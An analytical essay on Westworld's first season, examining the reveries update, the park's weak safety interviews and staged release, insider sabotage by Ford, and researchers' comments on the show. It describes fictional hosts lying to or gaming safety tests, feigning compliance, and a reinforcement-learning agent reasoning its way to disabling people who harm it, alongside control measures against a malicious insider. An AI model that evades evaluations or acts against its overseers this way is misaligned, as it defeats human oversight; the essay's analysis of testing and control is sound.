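Hosts could awaken without the update. Fetchland describes Arnold leading Dolores to consciousness before the park opened, and Maeve defied her makers for her daughter's sake a year before the reveries. Nor did the update awaken every host that received it. About 200 hosts did, and Bernard reported that most of those recalled were fine. The staff retired two, Walter and Abernathy. Including the sheriff, there were three known failures, or about 1.5%, although Clementine's nightmares suggest that the diagnostics missed milder cases.

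The update explains how memories could begin to affect so many hosts at about the same time, and it is the best explanation for what Walter and Abernathy remembered. It does not account for Arnold's voice, Dolores's ability to kill or Maeve's increased intelligence. On its own, it would probably have badly disturbed a few hosts and slightly improved the gestures of nearly 200 others.

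## Why did the park's checks not stop it?

The staff recalled the updated hosts about a day after the first malfunction, examined them and retired two. The examination was a poor way to find the fault. Dolores passed hers, then went home and killed a fly, though hosts were not supposed to be able to harm living things. Over the rest of the season, the people who should have been looking for the fault lied to each other and faked evidence, and Ford had one of them killed.

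### From release to recall

Ford slipped his gestures into the update at the last minute, without official approval. No character mentions anyone reviewing the code before it went out. Even Elsie, who programs hosts, learned of the gestures from Bernard after the release.

Theresa's QA department was badly placed to catch the problem before release because it seems to take charge of hosts only after they fail. DoomRocket's *Season One, Episode One* quotes her telling Bernard, "They're only yours until they stop working, Bernie. Then they're mine."

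She was worried about the update before a host broke down. According to Fandom, when she noticed unscheduled activity on a storage level, she sent Stubbs with an armored team to investigate, and they found Ford having a drink with one of his oldest hosts. Bernard reminded his colleagues that the hosts' design prevents them from hurting people, and that the park had gone over thirty years without a critical failure. But that record came from hosts without the reveries, so it was very weak evidence that the updated hosts were safe.

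Sheriff Pickett broke down soon afterward. Theresa wanted to recall all 200 updated hosts immediately, while 1,400 guests were in the park. Sizemore objected that the park sells 100 interconnected storylines, which can adjust to the loss of one character but not of 200. Bernard had not finished his diagnostics, but he assured Theresa that the sheriff's core code was intact, and she agreed to wait.

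Bernard's assurance covered only the sheriff, one host out of 200, and may not have addressed what went wrong even in him. In notes on the first episode of *Westworld*, Smythe observes that the sheriff's left eye seems to strain toward the fly on his cheek, and wonders whether he wanted to swat it but wasn't allowed to. If so, the rule against harming living things was working and helped cause the seizure, so checking only that the rule was still there would not have revealed the problem.

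Sizemore did not help Theresa in the meeting where she had to decide on a recall. He argued against one, then told her privately that evening that he opposed the update and wanted to roll it back.

Walter shot up a saloon the same night. Bernard now accepted that the update was to blame, and offered to roll the hosts back, clean them up and return them to work. Theresa thought this was too little, and ordered Stubbs to bring in and examine every updated host and decommission the faulty ones. Because of the delay, the park had lost several hosts and two guests had been badly frightened, though the harm could have been much worse.

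### Did the hosts go back to work with the reveries?

The rollback probably removed the update from every host except Clementine. By the third episode, Bernard calls the rollback a treatment for a symptom rather than a cure, according to Wherever I Look's review of *Westworld*, so the staff had evidently carried it out by then. In the seventh episode, Theresa says her team has rolled back all the other hosts and kept the update only in Clementine, according to Westworld Wiki's *Trompe L'Oeil*. She wanted to make the update look bad, but she had little reason to lie about the rollback to Ford and Bernard, who could have checked any host themselves.

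Much of the strangest behavior in the season may have come after the staff rolled back the update, which they suspected was the cause. This could be because the memories did lasting damage while the hosts had access to them, the rollback was incomplete, or the real cause was older than the update.

About 1,800 hosts had never received the reveries, so the staff could have compared them with the 200 that had, looking for signs of forbidden memories in both groups. If the signs were just as common in hosts without the update, Ford's gestures were probably not the cause, but a much higher rate in the updated hosts would mean that the update had probably had a lasting effect. Viewers never see anyone make this comparison, although Bernard eventually suspects the older code that Arnold wrote.

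### The safety interview

The staff interviewed Dolores to decide whether she could go back to work. Stubbs began by having a programmer turn off her emotions, which made her easier to question but also hid useful evidence. Abernathy's fear for his daughter, for example, had been one of the clearest signs that something was wrong with him.

The script also prompts the host to give the right answers. In the dialogue Smythe transcribed, the interviewer tells Dolores she has nothing to fear as long as she answers the questions correctly. Any host capable of lying would understand from this that it should lie.

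When Stubbs asked what her father had whispered, Dolores said he had told her not to tell anyone. Stubbs promised to keep the secret, and she gave him the line about violent delights. He then asked whether she had ever lied to the staff, and she said no. Her answer may have been true. She seems to have left out some of what her father said, but Stubbs didn't ask if there was more.

Her claim that she would never hurt a living thing is harder to interpret. She could have been lying, reciting a line the staff wrote for her, or sincerely but wrongly predicting her own behavior. Stubbs would have heard the same words in each case. He could have learned more by putting a fly on her neck while she was awake on her porch.

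The programmer helping Stubbs worried that the trauma involving Dolores's father might have affected her core programming, but she raised this only after completing the wipe, when some of the evidence was harder to reach. Stubbs was not concerned. He said the staff had repaired Dolores so many times that she was practically brand new, and added that she was the oldest host in the park.

Both facts should have worried him. New skin and limbs don't remove old memories, and the oldest host probably has more memories for a reverie to draw on than any other. Dolores was therefore one of the hosts that most needed careful examination. Instead, when Elsie wanted to examine her again, Bernard refused because Dolores had already been cleared.

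Bernard uses a better test in the seventh episode. A guest has told Hector Escaton, a bandit host, that he would like to mount a piece of Hector on the hood of his car, and hosts aren't supposed to hear about cars. Bernard asks Hector whether this made him question his world, then shows him pictures of the modern world. Hector says they don't look like anything to him. The pictures are the kind of thing that set off Abernathy, so Bernard doesn't have to rely entirely on what Hector believes about himself.

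A host that understood the test could still cheat. In the same episode, technicians freeze everyone in Maeve's saloon so they can take Clementine away. Maeve can keep moving, but she holds still and hides a knife, and the technicians don't notice. She could presumably also look at a photograph of a city and give the same answer Hector gave.

### Why passing the interview proves little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reveries have made 10 of the 200 updated hosts dangerous. Suppose the interview identifies only 20% of those hosts and never fails a healthy one. The staff would then retire two hosts and return 198 to the park, including eight dangerous ones.

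Before the interview, a host picked at random from the 200 had a 5% chance of being affected. For a host that passes, the chance is 8 in 198, or about 4%, so the interview has hardly changed what the staff should believe about Dolores. The table shows how much better the interview would have to be to make a real difference.

| Affected hosts identified | Hosts retired | Affected hosts returned | Chance that a cleared host is affected |
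|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 of 200 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 8 of 198 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 of 195 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 of 191 | 0.5% |

The staff in the story also retired two hosts. They would have retired the same number if only two hosts had been affected and the interview had been perfect, so they could not infer from that number how many they had missed.

Repeating the interview might not help much. If each interview had an independent 20% chance of catching an affected host, three rounds would still leave about five of the ten affected hosts in the park. But a host that passes by reciting a script will recite it again, so further rounds would not catch any more hosts.

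The staff needed to know how often the interview catches a faulty host. They could have begun to find out by trying it on Walter and Abernathy, two hosts they already knew were faulty. If either had calmly said that he would never hurt a living thing, Stubbs would have known not to trust the same answer from Dolores. But Ford asked Abernathy other questions, and viewers never see anyone give Walter the standard interview.

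### The case for the staged release

One could reply that the park's precautions worked fairly well. Only a tenth of the hosts had the update, and the staff had collected all of them by the night after Walter's rampage. No guest was injured. Had the park updated all 2,000 hosts at once, the same failure rate would have caused about 30 hosts to malfunction instead of three, and the park would have had no hosts without the update to keep the storylines going.

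This is a good argument for releasing the update in stages, whether or not the staff planned it that way. Theresa learned within a day that something was seriously wrong, which laboratory examinations had not shown.

A staged release works best for faults that are common and appear quickly. Suppose the update made one host in 1,000 violent. A group of 200 would have about an 82% chance of containing no violent hosts, and the staff would probably go on to update the rest. Slow faults are also easy to miss, because a host that needs several weeks to piece its memories together will look healthy on the second day.

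The park could also have chosen the first group more carefully. The sheriff carried a gun and led guests into the hills, and Clementine greeted customers at a saloon near the train station, so guests were helping to test the update without knowing it. It would have been safer to start with unarmed hosts that rarely met guests, or to try the update in a closed part of the park.

### What Bernard kept from Theresa

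Theresa ordered the recall without knowing who had written the code that probably caused the trouble. According to Fandom's recap, Bernard had not told her or anyone else about Ford's unofficial addition. This slightly overstates his secrecy, since he had explained the gestures to Elsie. But Theresa, who had to decide what to do about the update, thought the mistake was Bernard's.

If he had told her, she could have asked Ford how the gestures reached old memories and whether anything limited what they could reach. Even if Ford had refused to answer or lied, she would have known that the update contained a part nobody had approved, and her staff could have examined that part first.

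Bernard names the reveries in front of Theresa after Abernathy's breakdown, but he keeps misleading her about how well the repair has worked. In the third episode, Theresa tells him that the update issue needs to be fully resolved, according to AceShowbiz's *Westworld S1 E03*. She also asks him to tell her now if the hosts still have a problem, Showbiz Junkies reports. Katherine writes in her Fetchland recap that he lies to Theresa about the updates again. In the same episode, he describes the rollback as treating only a symptom.

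Theresa also discouraged inquiry. In the seventh episode, she criticizes Bernard for ignoring Elsie's concerns about hosts that could access their past experiences. Refinery29's *Westworld season 1 episode 7 recap* (2016) points out that he had ignored those concerns at Theresa's request.

### The massacre in Sweetwater

The guests would have noticed if 200 hosts had vanished, so the staff staged a massacre to explain their absence. Sizemore had planned a saloon robbery for the following week. He moved it forward, made it twice as bloody, and wrote Hector a new speech. Hector's gang shot people up and down the main street of Sweetwater. A guest named Craig shot Hector in the neck before he could finish the speech, and later had his picture taken with the body.

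The cover story worked very well. Craig was there when the sheriff broke down, and his wife, Lori, was so frightened that she insisted on going back, but after the massacre both were enjoying themselves. Guests who think every strange event is part of the show are unlikely to report a fault, though, so the park was losing 1,400 possible witnesses.

The massacre also made the hosts harder to examine. The staff were looking for hosts that remembered violence, and they prepared for this by exposing the hosts to a great deal of new violence. Dolores arrived in the laboratory with Teddy's blood on her. If she seemed disturbed, this might have been because of the reveries, her father's collapse or Teddy's death an hour or a day ago. (The robbery begins in daylight, but Elsie finds Dolores still crying over him after dark.)

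*HBO's Westworld Recap* describes Dolores's visions in the next episode as flashbacks to this shootout, but she may instead have been remembering the much older massacre that Arnold had her carry out. If the recap is right, the staff's cover story gave her one of the memories they would later have to worry about.

The staff may not have needed a massacre to collect the 200 hosts. When technicians come for Clementine in the seventh episode, they freeze the hosts in the saloon and carry her out while the guests are busy upstairs. Collecting 200 hosts this way would be much harder, but the staff could have spread the work over a few nights.

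### The smuggled data

Theresa was also helping to smuggle data out of the park, which gave her a reason to keep some of her colleagues from investigating too closely. The woodcutter who wandered off with a satellite transmitter was part of this scheme. Charlotte Hale, a Delos board member, explains the scheme's purpose in the seventh episode. The park holds 35 years of raw data, and Ford has never allowed anyone to keep a copy elsewhere. The board wants him to retire but fears that he will erase everything when he leaves.

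The board's worry was reasonable, and Theresa argues that Delos owned the data anyway. But Delos needed to protect its files from its own park director, so it couldn't easily tell its engineers what it was doing. The woodcutter appeared to malfunction just after a faulty update, so to Elsie and Stubbs he looked like another host whose programming was breaking down.

One investigation ended up covering two unrelated problems. Elsie had just worked out the pattern in Walter's killings when an alert came in about the woodcutter, and Bernard sent her to find him. She then traced the transmissions, which led her to Theresa instead of the reveries.

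It also damaged relations between two departments that needed to cooperate. Bernard's staff had been second-guessing QA's work on the woodcutter, and Theresa told him they should give as much attention to their own jobs as to QA's. This was fair, because his department was behind on its diagnostics. But his staff were also right to question QA's work, because Theresa was hiding the explanation.

### The rigged demonstration

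After losing the woodcutter, Charlotte and Theresa tried to show that Ford's creations were dangerous. They summoned Ford and Bernard to watch Clementine through a glass wall. Theresa's staff had coded another host to appear human to Clementine. Posing as a technician, he entered her room and beat her savagely while she begged for help. Stubbs stopped the beating, and the staff wiped Clementine's memory of it.

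When they ran the scene again, Clementine attacked first. She head-butted the technician, dislocated his shoulder and smashed his head against the glass until he fell. Stubbs ordered her to freeze, but she ignored him and walked toward him, so he shot her.

Theresa said the malfunctioning hosts had kept memories that should have been wiped, which had overloaded their decision-making until they could override their primary rules. Bernard asked whether she meant the hosts were acting on grudges, and she said yes. She accused him of releasing the code without vetting it. Charlotte gave him a chance to say who was responsible, but he did not name Ford, and Ford said nothing. Charlotte fired Bernard and said the company would have to rebuild the hosts from the ground up, which would take up to six months, according to TVmaze's *Trompe L'Oeil Recap*.

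The demonstration was fake. Bernard later tells Theresa that Clementine's code showed obvious signs of human tampering, and that a good coder would be working for him instead of QA. Frame Rated admits that it found the performance convincing at first, as the laboratory audience was meant to.

Theresa's demonstration would have been weak evidence even without the tampering. The accounts disagree about which software Clementine was running. In Westworld Wiki's account, Theresa says that Clementine still had the update, while according to TVmaze, the staff had returned her to an earlier version. In The Mary Sue's *Long-Suspected Secrets Got Revealed In Westworld's "Trompe L'Oeil"*, Clementine lacks the update during the beating and receives it before the second attack. But nobody in any of these versions compares how she reacts to a second attack with and without the update. Theresa needed this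 comparison to show that the reveries had caused the grudge, because any host might remember a beating that bad.

Theresa's claim about the hosts was still roughly true. Refinery29 notes that some hosts really were rebelling, but Clementine wasn't one of them. Bernard tells Theresa that she was essentially right and adds, "We don't know how the hosts work," a line Smythe records in notes on the seventh episode of *Westworld*.

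Theresa could have presented Walter's case honestly, since Elsie had the footage and storyline logs to support it. But Walter had spared the guests, and Charlotte wanted to show a host attacking someone it took for a person. They faked the evidence, which gave Ford a strong reason to dismiss a real danger.

They also destroyed what was probably the last working example of the update. If Theresa was telling the truth about the rollback, only Clementine still had it. Afterward, Sylvester pushed a drill up her nose into her brain. The park habitually destroyed the hosts from which it could have learned the most about the fault. Sylvester and Felix had apparently lobotomized Abernathy the same way, and Westworld Wiki counts Walter as another host that the staff lobotomized.

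The plan's purpose is unclear. The Mind Matters review of the episode suggests that Charlotte and Theresa wanted either to get rid of Bernard or to turn him against Ford, but finds neither explanation satisfying. The second fits the scene better, since Charlotte invites Bernard to blame someone else before she fires him. Either way, the park dismissed the engineer who best understood the problem and kept Ford, who had caused it.

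Ford probably knew about the plan. Charlotte discussed it with Theresa while Hector was tied to Charlotte's bed, and Lisa Joy has said that Ford can access what a host hears, according to GamesRadar+'s *6 questions I need answered after watching Westworld episode 7*.

### Theresa's murder and Bernard's memory

After his dismissal, Bernard went to see Theresa and told her he thought something was wrong with the hosts and that they were on the verge of some kind of change. It was the first time the heads of Behavior and QA had spoken fairly openly about the fault. Bernard took her to a remote cottage in the park where Ford had kept unregistered hosts.

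The cottage was missing from the park's surveys. Hosts do most of the surveying, and they are programmed not to see it. Bernard did not see the door to the basement until Theresa opened it. Downstairs she found a machine for making hosts and plans for Bernard himself, but he said the plans didn't look like anything to him. Ford then came in and told Bernard to kill her, and he did.

WGBH's *Westworld returns with more plot less philosophy* (2018) notes that most people at the park thought Bernard was human. Bernard thought so too. When Ford called him a host, he protested that he had a wife and had lost a son, and he plainly meant it. If someone had given him the safety interview on the morning of the day he killed Theresa, he would have answered honestly. At the start of the season, he had given the reassurance that hosts are designed so they can't hurt people, which was not true of him.

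Elsie had already disappeared. She had called Bernard the previous night to tell him about Theresa's part in the smuggling. In the morning, the staff system listed her as on leave, so her colleagues saw no reason to search for her. Bernard had attacked her himself but did not remember it, and he worried when he could neither reach her by phone nor locate her in the park. She survived, and in the second season she accuses him of choking her and leaving her for dead, according to PureWow's *'Westworld' Season 2, Episode 4 Recap*. Smythe compares Bernard's memory lapse to the way Dolores hid her gun in the hay and then forgot about it.

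Ford erased Bernard's memory of the murder as well, so Bernard could not check his conclusions against everything he had seen and done. He could have questioned every host in the park without learning that he was responsible for two of the crimes he was trying to explain.

The park therefore lost its three best investigators in about two days. Bernard recovered some of his lost memories in the ninth episode, when he relived several of his earlier meetings with Ford and learned that he was a copy of Arnold, as GamesRadar+'s *Westworld season 1 episode 9 the well tempered clavier recap* describes. He then knew more about what had gone wrong than anyone else on the staff, and Ford ordered him to shoot himself in the head.

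## Was the change an accident or Ford's plan?

When Bernard tells Ford in the first episode that the updated hosts are misbehaving, Ford calls the reveries a mistake before Bernard can. Katherine notes in her recap how quickly he uses the word. He does not seem sorry. He tells Bernard that evolution made every intelligent creature on Earth through mistakes, and that Bernard himself is the product of a great many. He adds that people have escaped evolution because they can cure diseases and keep the weak alive, so they are probably as good as they will ever get.

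Bernard is really a host whom Ford built, so Ford is deceiving him even as he confesses. The confession would be weak evidence even without that deception, because a man with a secret plan would also want his colleagues to think he had made a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an innocent Ford would confess to a mistake 90% of the time and a scheming Ford 80% of the time. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the confession would raise the chance of innocence only from 50% to about 53% (9/17).

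There are three main ways to read what Ford did. He may have misjudged the effects of a cosmetic change. He may have released the reveries to free the hosts and planned everything that followed. Or he may have pushed the hosts toward independence on purpose, without being able to dictate what each of them would do. Most of the evidence comes from the season finale.

### Arnold's death and Ford's change of mind

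In the finale, Ford repairs Dolores in the old laboratory under the church and explains why she killed Arnold. Arnold had become convinced that she was conscious and that the park would be a living hell for the hosts, so he wanted Ford to call off the opening. When Ford refused, Arnold had Dolores and Teddy kill all the other hosts. The staff could rebuild the hosts but couldn't bring Arnold back, so he had Dolores kill him too. He played his dead son's favorite song while he waited for her to shoot. According to Showbiz Junkies, Ford admits that the plan almost worked. He opened the park anyway, with money from William.

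Ford tells Dolores that she fired because Arnold made her, not because she wanted to. The Mary Sue's *Westworld's Season 1 Finale, "The Bicameral Mind"* suggests that this belief let him open the park without feeling guilty. He now speaks of mistakes that have taken him 35 years to undo. When he used the word "mistake" with Bernard, he meant a faulty piece of code, but here he seems to mean his refusal to listen to Arnold.

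Ford tells Bernard that grief changed his mind. Arnold's key insight was that suffering woke the hosts, and Inverse quotes Ford's definition of suffering as "the pain that the world is not as you want it to be." Tricycle's *The Dharma of Westworld* quotes Ford saying that he began to understand this when Arnold died and he suffered himself. (Tricycle says he is talking to Dolores, but he is talking to Bernard.) Ford adds that the hosts also needed time to understand their enemy and become stronger. TheWrap's *Untangling the Many Complex Plot Threads in the 'Westworld' Season Finale* identifies the enemy as humanity.

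Ford's belief that the hosts had to suffer is convenient for a man who ran the park for all those years. Asking the Wrong Questions' *Violent Delights* (2016) rates Arnold's philosophy as more impressive without Ford's addition that the hosts' repeated lives had to be harrowing. Gizmodo compares Ford to privileged people who glorify the pain of others. But Ford could sincerely hold a self-serving belief and act on it.

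That evening, Delos's board gathers for the launch of Ford's new narrative, *Journey Into Night*, and for his forced retirement. He tells them that the story begins with the birth of a new people and the choices they will make. He says it has a villain named Wyatt and a killing. Smythe's notes on the finale of *Westworld* quote him describing the killing as "This time by choice," which contrasts it with Arnold's death. Dolores then shoots Ford in the head and fires into the crowd, while retired hosts come out of the woods with guns that can hurt people.

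### Does Ford say why he released the reveries?

When Ford mentions the reveries in the finale, he is talking about an update from before the park opened. He tells Dolores that she eventually solved Arnold's maze, which was a test of empathy and imagination. According to Smythe's notes, he adds, "The key was a simple update that he made to you, called the reveries." So the idea was Arnold's, and Ford brought it back decades later. Dolores had a version of the reveries long before the recent update, so it matters less whether she was one of the 200 hosts that received it.

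Bernard then asks Ford whether Arnold slipped the reveries into the recent update. In The Mary Sue's recap, Ford avoids answering. Smythe reports that Ford denies Arnold is still around and fighting him, and Criminal Element also describes Ford correcting Bernard on this. These accounts are compatible. If Arnold is dead and has no hand in events, Ford must have added the code himself, but he can admit that without giving a reason.

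Viewers have inferred Ford's motive for adding the reveries. Refinery29 (2016) concluded that he planted them on purpose once he felt the hosts were ready. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 1 Finale Explained* places them in the last stage of a plan that took him decades. These inferences have good grounds. Ford knew what the code had done to Dolores. As Gizmodo points out, he also dug up the town where the massacre took place, revived the character of Wyatt, and left Dolores the gun she had used to kill Arnold. He might have carelessly brought back one feature of an old disaster because he found it charming, but he is much less likely to have brought back four that way.

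Nothing Ford says rules out that the update alone was an honest mistake, but he would have had to forget, while planning to wake the hosts, that this code was the key to waking the first one. He did not believe that Dolores was conscious when she killed Arnold, and he could have blamed the massacre entirely on Arnold's decision to merge her with Wyatt. He might then have remembered the reveries as harmless gestures, added them to please the guests, and built his final narrative around the results.

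### Why Arnold's theory begins with memory

Arnold wanted to put the bicameral mind at the top of his pyramid of memory, improvisation and self-interest. The idea comes from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in 1976 that one part of the early human brain issued commands and the other heard and obeyed them. He thought people became conscious when this arrangement broke down and they began to recognize their thoughts as their own. In dialogue quoted on IMDb, Bernard says he thought the theory was debunked. Ford replies that the theory may be wrong about human minds but could still serve as a blueprint for an artificial one.

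The higher levels of the pyramid all need memory. A host that forgets each day can rely on little but its script. If it remembers how yesterday went, it can try something else today. If it also remembers that it was the one who got hurt, it has a reason to care what happens today. And it can hardly work out whose voice it keeps hearing if each time it hears the voice seems like the first.

Dolores works this out in the finale. Alone in the laboratory, she imagines Arnold sitting across from her and asking whose voice she has been hearing. His voice becomes Ford's and then her own, and she sees herself sitting in his chair.

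Memory does not guarantee this result. Arnold later replaced the pyramid with a maze. Culturess quotes him as saying that each choice in it can bring a host closer to the center or send it "spiraling into madness." Bernard tells Maeve that a handful of hosts have woken over the years and that most went insane.

Ford's belief in suffering would give him a reason to restore the hosts' memories. The hosts had suffered for 35 years without being able to remember it, but the wipes left the old experiences in place. An update that reopened those memories would let the hosts use them. Den of Geek argues that Ford was waiting for the hosts to collect enough experience. If he was, he needed something like the reveries, and this is the best reason to think he released them deliberately.

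### How much could Ford have planned?

Refinery29 goes further and counts every scene of apparent rebellion as part of Ford's plan, which is too broad. The woodcutter was carrying data for the board, and Maeve had defied Ford himself a year earlier. Ford also let the staff roll back the update within days, apparently without resisting, which should have been a disaster for him if he had been relying on it to free the hosts all at once.

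Some of Ford's other behavior is hard to reconcile with any theory in which he wanted the hosts awake. He kept erasing the memories of hosts that woke, which Mind Matters' *Westworld Episode 10 Review (Part Two)* calls a cheat by the writers. He may have been protecting them, since according to Digital Trends he warns Bernard in the ninth episode that people would wipe out the hosts if they broke free. In a line from the eighth episode that Favard quotes, he says that consciousness does not exist. He says this of people too, so he may mean only that people have nothing the hosts lack, not that hosts could never wake. Frame Rated complains that the finale never firmly connects everything Ford did, and some of these loose ends may be the writers' fault.

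The idea that Ford deliberately pushed the hosts without knowing what would result explains more of what happened. It also fits his remarks on evolution better. Evolution produces many variations, most of them useless or harmful, and the few that work survive. Ford gave the same code to 200 hosts with 200 different pasts. If each had a 1% chance of waking, to use an invented number, there was about an 87% chance that at least one would wake, though he could not have guessed which, and any given host would probably disappoint him. On this reading, he was telling Bernard the truth when he called the reveries a mistake, because he was deliberately using mistakes to try to wake a host.

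Ford didn't leave everything to chance. The hosts that come out of the woods at the gala are retired ones from cold storage. Joy told TVLine that they are less present than Dolores because technicians had drilled into their heads, so they are very unlikely to have reasoned their way to a rebellion. Ford probably sent them, just as he would send hosts playing bandits to rob a saloon.

### Did Dolores choose to shoot Ford?

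Ford's new narrative required Dolores to kill him, so she may still have been following his orders. When asked about this in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q*, Nolan said the end of the season plays with "the difference between having your actions dictated and having them understood." He said Dolores made a choice, but Ford, as her creator, could understand on some level that she was going to make it.

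Nolan, who studied programming in college, used it to explain the idea. A simple program either works or it doesn't. As programs get more complicated, their behavior becomes harder to predict, and even a programmer who wrote every line can be surprised by it. Someone who went through the code piece by piece should still be able to work out exactly what the machine will do.

Someone can predict a choice without controlling it. A woman who has had lunch with the same colleague for years may know that he will order the soup, but he still chooses it. Ford did much more than predict what Dolores would do. He let people abuse her for decades, gave her back the gun and the blue dress from the first massacre, and asked whether she knew who she had to become to leave. Den of Geek calls this conditioning rather than programming. Gizmodo is less sure, since the part of her that kills is still Wyatt,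 whom Arnold put there.

One possible way to distinguish the two killings is by whether Dolores's own reasons made a difference. They made none when she killed Arnold, because the idea of killing the hosts horrified her and she did it anyway once he had changed her code. Her reasons do seem to matter when she kills Ford. By then she remembers what the guests did to her and has learned that William, whom she loved, became one of the worst of them. If she had remembered 35 years of kindness instead, she would probably have had little reason to use the gun on the table.

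The events of the day support this, though not conclusively. In the graveyard that afternoon, Dolores holds a gun to William's head and doesn't fire. That night, after she recognizes the voice as her own, she shoots Ford and then the guests. But Ford repaired her in between, and he could have removed whatever had stopped her. Bernard, standing among the guests, also whispers the line about violent delights that Arnold spoke just before his death. She probably can't hear him, but the whisper gives some support to viewers who think she is still obeying a command.

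Doux Reviews (2016) interprets the finale as a question about what free will can mean for Dolores when Ford knows what she will do of her own accord. Nolan answers that foreknowledge alone does not take the choice away. Ford still bears much of the responsibility, because he arranged the circumstances in which she was likely to choose murder.

### Why Maeve gets off the train

Bernard reads Maeve's code on a tablet and finds a storyline called "Escape," in which she recruits allies and gets to the train. As he starts to describe what happens when she reaches the mainland, she snaps the tablet in half and insists that she is in control. She then does what he described until she is seated on the train. There she sees a mother with her daughter, looks at a note giving the location of the host who played her own daughter, and walks back into the park.

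Mind Matters points out that the screen shows Maeve's script continuing to the mainland, so she breaks it by leaving the train. Den of Geek considers the scene ambiguous because Bernard never finishes reading. Gizmodo suspects that the note was also part of the storyline and gave her a reason to stay. Nolan's description favors a real departure from the script. He told TVLine that the next step of her programming was to get on the train and go, and that staying is potentially her first real choice.

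She may not have needed free will to do it. The staff had given her a drive to protect her daughter, and somebody later gave her an order to leave. Mind Matters suggests that a robot with two conflicting instructions and no rule for choosing between them could show a kind of consciousness by picking one, but that a real robot would glitch. A more modest explanation is that the drive and the order were closely matched, and seeing the mother and child made the drive the stronger of the two.

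In the formula r = f(s, m), a host's response depends on its build, its memories and whatever is in front of it. Ford could read Maeve's build and memories, but to predict her response he would also have had to know who would be sitting across from her on the train. So even with perfect knowledge of her code, he might not have known what she would do that evening.

Ford could reasonably have guessed that Maeve would give up her freedom to look for her daughter. When he tried to take away her memory of the girl a year earlier, she stabbed herself in the throat. It is harder to tell whether he wanted her to go back, since he dies before anyone can ask him.

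### Who failed to foresee what?

The reveries produced an unanticipated change only from certain people's points of view, and these people were wrong about different things.

| Who | What they expected | What they did not foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Theresa | Trouble from an update | That Ford had written the faulty part |
| Bernard and Elsie | More lifelike gestures | That hosts would regain earlier builds |
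| Charlotte and the board | That Ford might erase their data | Armed hosts at his retirement party |
| William | That Ford would never let hosts fight back | That one would shoot him that night |
| Ford | That Dolores would choose to kill him | Possibly Maeve's return |
| Maeve | An escape that she had planned | That someone had written it for her |

The board had the least excuse. Charlotte had helped fake a demonstration in which a host acted on a grudge, so she had at least thought about the danger. But on the day of the gala, according to The Mary Sue's recap, Ford asked whether she was worried that he would sabotage the hosts before he left, and she said she wasn't, because she knew him. She then attended the gala, where hosts mingled with the guests and one host gave shooting lessons.

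William, more than anyone else, wants the hosts to fight back, and he has spent years trying to provoke them. He smiles when a bullet hits his arm. An unexpected change can still be welcome. William and Ford think the park is working properly for the first time, while the staff consider the change a malfunction.

### Protecting the park from its founder

Staged releases and rollbacks work well against accidents, partly because the person who wrote the code usually wants to find the faults too. An insider who causes a fault deliberately wants it to stay hidden, and he knows how the staff will look for it.

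In the earlier example, testers who ran 500 of a host's 50,000 possible cases at random had about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. If an insider knows in advance which 500 they will run, he can keep every dangerous case outside them, and the chance falls to zero. The testers can get back to 10% by choosing new cases at random each time and keeping them secret from him, though the secrecy wouldn't help if the change were an accident.

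A rollback also removes only the changes the staff know about. After they withdrew the reveries, Ford still had the gun, Maeve's script and a basement full of retired hosts. Staff who believe the change was an accident will study the update, but if they suspect its author, they also have to check everything else he could have changed, which in Ford's case is nearly the whole park.

With some ordinary precautions, Delos could have made Ford's plan much harder to carry out. It could have required a second person to approve every change before release, which would have forced Ford to describe the reveries to someone or lie about them. It could have kept its records of changes somewhere he couldn't edit them. It could also have canceled Arnold's access code when he died, but the code still worked more than thirty years later. Sylvester finds that someone used it to alter Maeve, and TheWrap concludes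 that Ford made the changes credited to Arnold. An alarm on the canceled code would have exposed Ford the first time he tried to use it.

These measures slow down honest work, and few companies like to treat a founder as a suspect. They also require a reviewer outside Ford's control, such as Theresa, with the authority to stop a release. Bernard was the obvious choice as head of Behavior, but Ford had built him, could give him orders, and could erase anything he found out, so his approval would have added little to Ford's own. Delos also needed a way to shut down the hosts without relying on the park's own systems. On the night of the gala, a security lockdown sealed the technicians inside their control room before the shooting began.

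## How have engineers and AI researchers used the story?

AI researchers began commenting on *Westworld* during its first season, and software engineers soon used the park as an example of how not to release an update. Most of them wrote about the series as a whole, so they usually list the reveries as one item among several.

### Memory and control

Two days after the finale, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published Ariel Conn's *Westworld Op-Ed* (2016). Conn pointed out that one man could change the hosts however he liked without a safety check, that the hosts seemed to remember their mistreatment, and that, according to one character, a single line of code kept them from harming people. The article avoids spoilers for the finale and lists deliberate misuse and small glitches that turn deadly as separate dangers. The reveries were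 probably both, since the staff saw a glitch and Ford most likely released the update on purpose.

Conn asked Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, whether a robot could feel pain. Riedl thought the closest equivalent was in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives positive or negative rewards, and adjusts its behavior. He said a negative reward would be more like losing points in a computer game than being hurt. If the staff completely erased a robot's memory every night, it would be as though nothing had happened. But a robot that kept some memories could learn which actions or people made it lose points, and plan how to lose as few as possible. Riedl warned that this could include acting to stop people before they harmed it.

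An example with made-up numbers shows how the robot might reason. A host loses 100 points whenever a guest shoots it, which happens on one day in five, so it loses an average of 20 points a day by staying in its loop. It would lose 10 by hiding in the hills, because it would miss the rewards for doing its job, and 3 by disabling the guest, because that takes some effort. A host with no memory doesn't know how often guests shoot it, so it has no reason to leave its loop, but a host that remembers would disable the guest. If the designers added a penalty of 50 points for harming a guest, the host would hide instead, which is safer but still leaves the park without one of its characters.

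The host in this example doesn't need to be conscious or bear a grudge. Dolores's escape from the ranch fits Riedl's description fairly well, since she remembers being shot and leaves before it can happen again. Walter fits less well, because he kills hosts that have killed him but leaves the guests alone. Riedl's account could explain this if the ban on harming guests worked like a very large penalty.

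Complete erasure would also require more than deleting the system's record of the events. A reinforcement-learning system usually stores what it has learned in the numbers that determine its behavior, so the lesson would remain unless the staff reset those numbers too.

A few days later, in Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016), the writer Cody Delistraty asked Simon Stringer, who directed an Oxford center for theoretical neuroscience and AI, whether people could strictly limit an AI while letting it access memories and modify its own programming. The question comes close to describing the reveries. Stringer said it was difficult to know what control people might have. He expected machines that really understood the world to act autonomously and unpredictably.

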